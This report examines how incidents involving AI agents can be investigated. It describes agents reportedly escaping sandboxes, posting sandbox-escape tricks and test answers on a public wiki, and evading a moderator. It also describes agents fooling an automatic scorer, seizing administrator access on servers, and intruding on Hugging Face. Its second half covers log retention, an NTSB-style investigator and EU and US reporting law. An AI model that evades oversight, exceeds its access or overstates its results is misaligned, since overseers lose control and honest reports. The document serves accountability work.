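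Critics found this far too weak. They objected that three people had six days, that the terms ruled out questions about causes, and that a report isn't independent if the company it examines can edit it and withhold the next invitation. These objections are fair, though OpenAI supplied the data that exposed the weakness of its first selection. The researchers reached their own conclusions about what the agents did in those five or six days, but they had much less freedom to decide what else to investigate.

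On August 26 the researchers published their 91-page account alongside OpenAI's 37-page one (Fortune, 2026). Readers who relied on summaries could easily be misled. For example, Common Dreams, describing an opinion article about the findings, wrote that the agents had hidden their behavior from OpenAI's human workers, although the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer.

### What outsiders found on the open web

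Nine days later, a group with no access to OpenAI's records announced that it had found AI agents active on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Seetharaman and Satter, in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported for Reuters on September 4 that the agents had taken over the site and had been writing on it since May. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd had discovered the activity in late August while searching the web for signs of agents.

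The agents used the wiki to share test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions, much as others later used the Artifactory server. TechSpot describes one agent posting a trick for getting past its sandbox and a second reporting 14 minutes later that it had worked. When a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order in June, an agent made a backup whose name began with "ZZZ" so that the moderator would reach it last.

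The published counts differ. Seetharaman and Satter give more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. Fortune (2026) says the activity lasted about two months. One edit can contain several messages, which may explain why the edit and message counts differ. The number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700, because an agent can use several names and two agents can choose the same one.

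Nobody outside OpenAI could look up which company ran these agents, so the researchers relied on several clues:

- About half the agents had names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can type such a name, though it would be an odd way to frame a company.
- Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do a great many other companies.
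- TechSpot also mentions requests from ChatGPT to fetch pages. An ordinary ChatGPT user could have caused these.
- OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly after the episode. This is more specific, but it shows that they were interested in the site, not that OpenAI's agents had written on it.

The four clues are stronger together, since somebody else's agents would be unlikely to produce them all. Two people familiar with the matter also told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks. TechSpot cautioned that nobody had independently confirmed the attribution.

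OpenAI first replied that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen. It had asked for a copy before publication, but Reuters and the researchers had refused. A copy would have let OpenAI check the messages against its transcripts, but also given it time to prepare its public response. Without denying that the agents were OpenAI's, its spokesperson added that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report about that incident.

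The two sides also disagree about OpenAI's own investigation. Four people told Seetharaman and Satter that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into the wider pattern and had met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. The wiki's pages can't settle this, because the answer is in OpenAI's internal messages and its employees' memories.

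Others soon joined the search. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers finding one new site after another, and Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that researchers had linked OpenAI's agents to a dozen more sites. Von Arx's group soon had credible finds on 23 previously unreported sites, but she warned that all such estimates were incomplete. Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said that OpenAI hadn't contacted him. Small hosts like him may hold the only server logs of an episode and have no reason to preserve them until someone asks for them.

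OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents were active on Hugging Face in May. On May 13, an agent looking for a protein file searched the site with a user's token that was already public, and on May 26, agents built the relay there. An outsider who found the relay would have had little chance of connecting it with OpenAI, because the agents were using other people's accounts. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the relay to the July intrusion, but an outsider couldn't check this, because any evidence of a link would be in OpenAI's transcripts and training records.

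Public evidence can be much better when agents use a service that keeps a history. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, studied the July intrusion through the public Hugging Face repositories where agents had stored tools and stolen data. A repository normally records when each change arrived and which account made it, so an investigator can order the changes without help from either company. Swarm traces' figure of 700 attacking agents is weaker independent confirmation, because Wijk and colleagues had already published the same figure from the transcripts.

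Investigators also have to avoid assuming that similar behavior at different sites is connected. The July agents probably began their messages with "zz" because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put those messages first. An agent on DseWiki used "ZZZ" for its page because it wanted the page to come last. Two unconnected groups could easily have chosen the same letters.

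Outsiders can therefore use public traces to establish what somebody wrote, when it appeared, and often who copied whom. They usually can't tell which model was running, what its instructions were, or whether anybody at the company knew. An agent's report that a trick worked doesn't prove that it did. Traces also disappear when companies clean up. OpenAI preserved the agents' files at Organization 1 before arranging their removal, but outsiders who hadn't already copied the files can no longer check OpenAI's account against them.

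### When the operator is hostile

OpenAI had strong reasons to cooperate once it knew what had happened. Suppose instead that A is a criminal group that sent its agent to steal C's data. A won't hand over the real transcript and may forge one. C still has its own logs, and B can identify the account that rented the sandbox, though A may have opened that account with a stolen card. Investigators have to find another copy of the agent's instructions and reasoning.

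The company that serves the model may have a record of the agent's activity across several organizations. In November 2025 Anthropic published a report on a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed with high confidence was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, closing accounts and notifying organizations. It estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decisions in each attack.

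No single target could have connected the attacks, because each would have seen only the intruder on its own network. Anthropic could connect them through the accounts that had sent the instructions. It could also see that the operators had falsely told Claude it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security company, which a victim's logs would not have shown.

Anthropic's view was also incomplete. Claude sometimes overstated its results, such as by claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work, so an investigator who counted successes from the transcripts would have counted too many. Only the targets could confirm what the intruders had reached. Other defenders couldn't check much either, because Anthropic named no victims and published no addresses or file hashes that they could search for in their own logs. An attacker can also divide the work among several providers,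 or run an open-weight model, in which case no provider has a record.

The other possible source is a machine the attacker used. The Modal customer's sandbox was one such machine in the July case, although the agents there weren't working for a criminal. A machine like that can contain scripts, stolen files and notes about several victims, whichever models the attacker used. If the attacker ran an open-weight model on the machine, it may hold the only transcript.

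| | Model provider's records | Attacker's machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Best for** | Instructions, reasoning and links between targets | Tools, stolen data and work done with several models |
| **Likely gaps** | Work done with other models; what happened after the last tool call | Anything the attacker deleted or did elsewhere |
| **Main risk of error** | The model invented or exaggerated a result | The attacker planted files |
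| **How investigators get it** | The provider volunteers it, or a court orders it | The machine's owner or host agrees, the police seize it, or the attacker leaves it open |

Breaking into an attacker's computer is a crime in many countries, even when the victim does it, and the computer may belong to another victim, as the Modal sandbox did. The hosting provider can often copy the machine lawfully and keep a proper custody record.

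With both sources, investigators can also estimate how many victims they haven't found. Suppose the provider's records show 30 targets, a seized machine shows 20, and 15 are on both lists. The lists contain 35 different targets. The machine's list includes half of the provider's targets (15 of 30), so if it also includes half of all the others, the total is

30 × 20 / 15 = 40

and about five remain unknown. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by catching and marking some animals and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The estimate depends on the two lists being independent. If the attacker used that machine mainly for jobs done with that provider's model, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

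### An accident investigator for AI agents

Outsiders currently need an invitation, a leak or a legal threat to see the records. Inzonex's *Alabama subpoenas OpenAI* reports that Alabama's attorney general ordered OpenAI to answer questions about the July incident by September 14, under laws on deceptive trade practices and consumer protection. A state can subpoena records that METR's researchers never saw. But its lawyers are looking for violations, and they may never publish the technical details that would help other companies.

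METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the July case shows the need for better rules on sharing information. One way to do both would be to create a permanent body modeled on air-accident investigators such as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for causes and recommends changes but can't fine anyone.

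The NTSB can demand records and take custody of wreckage. An AI investigator with similar powers in July could have examined what happened in May and in the week after July 13. It could have asked Organization 1 who had logged in to the agents' storage account, and required OpenAI to let it run the internal model in a sealed environment. It could also have collected a small wiki host's logs before they expired.

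Air-accident investigators already have a way to handle records as sensitive as reasoning traces. US law bars the NTSB from publishing cockpit voice recordings, but it can release a written transcript of the relevant parts. People investigating an AI incident could likewise read everything and publish only the passages that support their findings. Collecting companies' models and details of their unpatched flaws in one place would be unwise, because it would attract attackers. The investigators could instead work on the companies' premises, as Wijk and colleagues did, though unlike in that case, the company couldn't edit the report.

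The NTSB also needs technical help from manufacturers and airlines, so it lets their engineers join the fact-finding but not write its analysis. It bars anyone who represents claimants or insurers from taking part. The same arrangement would suit AI incidents, because few outsiders could understand OpenAI's research network without help from its staff.

US courts can't admit the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for witnesses to be frank. Victims can still sue and use the underlying facts. A similar rule for AI investigations would help Hugging Face less in court than a published finding of fault would, but it would remove one of OpenAI's reasons for sending every question through lawyers.

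The body's cost would be modest by the industry's standards. The NTSB has about 400 employees and a budget of roughly $140 million a year. Wijk and colleagues used about $67,000 of model time a day, which would come to $6 million over 90 days. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so the body couldn't fully investigate every incident. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* alone documented 44, and most would have to get a short review.

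The US has tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created in 2022 and examined major computer intrusions but couldn't compel anybody to give evidence. It was still useful. In its review of a 2023 theft of government email from Microsoft's cloud, it criticized Microsoft for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft online for months after acknowledging the error to the board. But in January 2025 the government dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another major intrusion. A new body would need legal protection from the government as well as from the companies.

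Forcing companies to hand over records could also make the evidence worse. OpenAI voluntarily searched millions of old runs for misconduct and let outsiders read raw reasoning traces. A company that expected a government body to demand such material might store less of it and stop looking for past misconduct. This is a serious objection, because investigators can't use legal powers to obtain traces that nobody kept.

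Aviation rules require the recorders as well as the investigation, so an airline can't remove a cockpit recorder because it fears what the tape might reveal. AI companies would need a similar duty to keep records, and protecting frank witnesses would make that duty easier to accept. Under voluntary disclosure, a company also chooses which incidents to reveal. Seetharaman and Satter report that OpenAI had known about the German wiki for weeks when outsiders revealed it.

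The comparison with aviation is weakest at the start of an investigation. A plane crash is hard to hide, but an agent can break into a system without its operator or its victim noticing, and an operator that does notice may keep quiet. The body would therefore depend on companies being required to report incidents, and on outsiders continuing to look for incidents the companies missed.

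## How long records are kept and what the law requires

Companies delete most of their logs on a schedule, often to save storage or protect privacy. An investigation can go back only as far as the oldest surviving records.

### Counting back from the alert

OpenAI's investigation began with an alert at 12:03 on July 19, 2026. The table shows how many days a log entry about each earlier event had to be kept to still be available then.

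| Event | Time (UTC) | Retention needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write their first file to the Artifactory server | April 20, 07:59 | 91 days |
| An agent posts the first message-board note | May 12, 17:06 | 68 days |
| The agents' relay on Hugging Face starts working | May 26, 20:53 | 54 days |
| Agents get administrator access to Artifactory | June 26, 20:15 | 23 days |
| First recovered action in Hugging Face's record | July 9, 02:28 | 11 days |

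An investigator with only thirty days of logs, going back to June 19, would have seen agents attacking Artifactory during ExploitGym, a hacking test, and might well have blamed the test. The May records point instead to ordinary training tasks with missing materials. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it couldn't open, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch them. The first message-board note, posted four days later, was a request for a missing protein file.

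Ninety days of logs would have barely reached back to April 20. If the software deleted each entry exactly 90 days after writing it, it would have deleted the entry for the first file about four hours before the alert.

OpenAI's report doesn't give the retention periods for its own logs. The company also had other evidence, including transcripts and the server storage it preserved on July 5. But the calculation applies to any log:

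oldest surviving entry = date deletion stops − retention period

Stopping deletion earlier helps as much as keeping logs longer. If OpenAI had stopped deleting its 30-day logs at the June 27 alert, the remaining logs would have gone back to May 28, two days too late to cover the relay. Stopping around May 26, when an internal team noticed the message board, would have preserved logs back to about April 26.

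When several companies are involved, each stops deleting logs on a different day. In the A-B-C case, C might notice the download after 12 days and need 5 more to trace the address to B. If B's lawyers then took 15 days to approve the request, 32 days would have passed, and B would have already deleted its record of the download if it kept connection logs for 30 days. The link between A's logs and C's would then be missing, even if both sets of logs were complete.

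### The theft of government email in 2023

In May and June 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, much as OpenAI's agents later did with Artifactory's key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) shows how much the investigation depended on which logs each victim had bought.

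The State Department noticed the theft first. It paid for a higher tier of service that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The rule raised alerts on June 16, and the department contacted Microsoft that day. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later re-enacted the theft and concluded that the intruders couldn't have avoided creating entries in this log.

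The Commerce Department didn't have the higher tier. Microsoft told the department about the intrusion on June 23 and then switched on the detailed log, which captured only new activity. Microsoft had never collected the earlier entries for Commerce and could share only parts of other logs. Microsoft first reported that the theft from Commerce began on June 21, but later logs showed that the first access was on June 6. British victims also lacked the detailed log, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't properly check what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

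Microsoft's own records had gaps too. Microsoft dated the start of the intrusion to May 15, but it had relied on logs normally kept for 30 days, and the board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier. Microsoft also had no logs showing how the intruders got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses but still hadn't found the answer nine months later, so it was unclear whether the intruders had taken other keys.

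Some evidence survived on a server the intruders had rented. The US government used a legal order to get a copy of the server's disk, and the State Department found another compromised account by analyzing the copy.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies give customers logs of all access to their business data, including the cloud company's own access, at no extra charge, and keep those logs for at least six months by default. For signing keys, it recommended keeping access logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and keeping some valuable logs for ten years or more. Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, so under this recommendation it would have kept the key's logs from 2016 until at least June 2025.

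In July 2023, Microsoft announced that it would add more detailed logs to its standard tier at no extra charge and raise that tier's default retention from 90 to 180 days. A log kept for 180 days would have covered every event in the OpenAI table. But customers still have to read the logs, and the board heard that few organizations had analyzed MailItemsAccessed in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

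### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but only if the Act classes them as high-risk. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor the system in use. The article leaves the details open except for remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in public places, whose logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

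Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, the company that supplies the AI system, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Sharif's draft log format recommends 12 months for high-risk systems and six for others, but it wrongly attributes the legal minimum to Article 12.

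The words "under its control" limit how useful this would be in an investigation across companies. Even if A's agent were high-risk, these articles would not require B to keep its network log, because B neither supplied nor used the AI system.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to Latham & Watkins, providers must promptly notify the national market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules. The limit is usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but it is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider can send an incomplete report first.

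The provider must then investigate. Until it informs the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. For example, A couldn't rewrite the live agent's system prompt to see whether the agent still misbehaved, but it could try this on a copy. The provider must give notice but doesn't need permission. Because the provision applies to investigations, it doesn't clearly prevent a company from shutting down a dangerous agent, and it doesn't protect logs at other companies.

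### The postponed dates

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from August 2, 2028.

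It is less clear when Article 73 starts to apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave the date as August 2026. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the delayed duties in its description of the provisional deal, but the final regulation doesn't name Article 73 among the provisions it postpones. The most natural reading is that the article has applied since August 2, 2026, but that nobody yet has a clear duty under it, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Commission had not yet published its final guidance on the article.

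High-risk systems on the market before their deadline will fall under the European Union's rules only if their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Agents often get new models and tools, and it isn't obvious which of these changes will count as significant.

Many agents will never fall under the AI Act's logging rules. Classification as high-risk depends largely on a system's intended purpose, so a programming assistant or A's purchasing agent would normally not qualify, whatever credentials it acquires. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. This would probably cover OpenAI's runs of ExploitGym on its internal research model. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that term refers to planned tests, so it doesn't cover an escape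 from a sandbox.

Keeping a system in-house doesn't exempt a company from the rules. For example, a company that builds a high-risk hiring agent and uses it on its own applicants in the EU has put the agent into service.

### Other reporting and retention rules

The EU's separate duties for general-purpose models already apply, and the National Law Review warns that the Omnibus did not broadly pause AI regulation. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, which the law calls models with systemic risk, to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Providers can report an incident without admitting wrongdoing.

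The details are in a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed. Commitment 9 of the code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's reporting template follows that commitment. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, so if the intrusion counted as a serious breach, the first report was due by July 25. The duty to report would be clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market, than for the internal model that did most of the damage.

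California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most such incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and the developer wasn't testing for such behavior. The July agents' attempts to fool the scorer might qualify, but a lawyer could reasonably argue that an automatic scorer isn't a control. California exempts these reports from public-records requests, so outsiders may never see them. Unlike the EU, California also requires large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

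New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline, 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, but isn't due to take effect until January 1, 2027.

A 2021 White House memorandum, M-21-31, requires US federal agencies to keep most logs for 12 months in storage they can search quickly and another 18 months in cheaper archives. It doesn't bind private companies such as OpenAI or Hugging Face in their own research.

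| Rule | Reporting deadline | Minimum retention | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)** | None | Six months for logs | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| **AI Act, Article 73** | Two to 15 days | None | Applies formally, with little practical effect |
| **EU code for general-purpose models** | Two to 15 days | Five years for incident documentation | In use, but voluntary |
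| **California, SB 53** | 15 days, or 24 hours | None for agent logs | In force since January 2026 |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | 72 hours | None for agent logs | Starts in January 2027 |
| **US memorandum M-21-31** | None | 30 months for most logs | Federal agencies only |

None of these rules expressly requires a company to keep reasoning traces, or to give a request an identifier that other companies will also log. The EU code comes closest to requiring reasoning traces, because it calls for the chain of events and an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident. A company could use reasoning traces for that analysis if it still had them. The lack of a rule on shared identifiers is a bigger gap, because A, B and C could each obey every rule in the table and still be unable to match their logs.

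### Reasons to delete records

European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Investigating security incidents is a legitimate reason to keep some logs, but the possibility that an agent misbehaved would be a weak reason to keep every customer's conversations for ten years. People can also ask a company to erase their data, though the company may keep what it needs for legal duties or legal claims.

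Erasure conflicts with tamper-evident logs because deleting a record breaks the hash chain. Sharif proposes replacing the record with a "tombstone" that shows when and why the company deleted it and preserves its hash, so that the link to the next record can still be verified. This is sensible, but a dishonest operator could delete the record of a theft and label the deletion a privacy request. An auditor should be able to compare the tombstones with the requests the company actually received.

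Data protection law can also help investigators. If C's order table contained personal data covered by the EU rules, C would generally have 72 hours after discovering the breach to notify a regulator. It would also have to document the facts of the breach, its effects and C's response.

Some customers sign a zero-retention contract, under which the model provider processes their requests without storing the text. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want this, and it also protects the customer if somebody later breaks into the provider. But it removes the records that investigators rely on when the operator is hostile. Without stored requests, Anthropic would have had much less to work with when it traced the 2025 attacks. A contract can reduce this risk by letting the provider keep requests that its safety systems flag, though requests from attacks those systems miss would still not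 be stored.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets, though they can do that by restricting access to the logs. Their lawyers may prefer to keep logs only briefly because an old log can become evidence against the company.

A court can override a company's retention policy and its users' choices to delete their data. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would normally delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted themselves, but not the data of customers with zero-retention contracts. OpenAI objected that the order undermined its privacy promises to people who had nothing to do with the case. The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, but OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved.

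The publishers had reason to worry that deleted conversations contained copies of their articles. They couldn't say in advance which users were relevant, so the order covered almost everyone. An investigator looking for C's stolen key can make a much narrower request, covering the runs that used that key, the accounts behind them, and a few days before and after.

### Keeping the useful records longer

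A company doesn't have to choose one period for everything. It could keep bulky, sensitive text for a few months and the small details that identify a run for much longer. One possible schedule is:

| Records | Kept for | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts, including reasoning traces | 180 days | Establishing what the agent did and what it wrote about why |
| Run numbers, credential identifiers, destinations, times and file hashes | Two years | Finding the run that used a stolen key |
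| Records of issued credentials and access to signing keys | Life of the credential or key, plus two years | Showing who could have used it |
| Hashes of the logs, held by an outsider | Indefinitely | Checking whether a surviving log has changed |

This also saves storage. At 3.8 megabytes for a run of 300 tool calls, 10,000 runs a day would produce 38 gigabytes daily, or about 27.7 terabytes over two years. Keeping the full text for 180 days would take 6.8 terabytes, and keeping one kilobyte of identifying details per call for two years would add 2.2 terabytes, for a total of 9 terabytes, or about a third as much.

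An investigator who arrives after a year can find records of the agent's run but not of its reasoning. A legal hold, an order inside a company to stop deleting records that may matter, can prevent this if it comes early enough. US companies generally have to preserve evidence once they reasonably expect a lawsuit. They may not expect one until weeks after the first alert, especially if staff think the problem is a faulty server.

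Software could start a temporary hold as soon as a serious alert fires. The hold would preserve the records of the run, its credentials and any other runs that used those credentials, and would expire after 30 days unless a person extended it. Most alerts will be false, but keeping a few runs for an extra month costs little. The hold should also cover shared servers that the run wrote to. Hundreds of the July agents' runs shared the message board, so a hold on one run would have been too narrow.

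Legal holds are harder to extend to other companies. C can ask B to stop deleting records, but a letter alone may not oblige B to do so. US authorities can require a communications or cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90, without a court order, though they still need the proper legal process to read them. A victim that wants another company's logs should therefore contact the police without waiting to work out everything that happened.

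For the most sensitive records, a company can encrypt the text and split the key so that nobody can open it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979. A small example shows how it works. Let the secret key be 42, and choose another number at random, such as 17. These define a line:

f(x) = 42 + 17x

A gets the point f(1) = 59, an outside auditor gets f(2) = 76, and an independent trustee gets f(3) = 93. Any two of them can recover the key. A and the trustee, for instance, find the slope, (93 − 59) / (3 − 1) = 17, and subtract it from 59 to get 42. One point isn't enough, because a line through it can have any slope. (Real systems use enormous numbers and do the arithmetic modulo a prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.)

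With a separate key for each run, A and the auditor could open the run that used C's key without exposing any other customer's data. If A refused, the auditor and the trustee could open it together, provided someone other than A had a copy of the encrypted file. When the retention period ended, destroying any two of the three shares would make every copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, as long as nobody had kept the whole key.

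Encrypted personal data is still personal data, so companies would still need a reason to keep it and a date to destroy it. Splitting the key also slows access, and responders may need a transcript within minutes during an attack. A should therefore keep recent transcripts readable to a small security team and split the keys only after the first few weeks.
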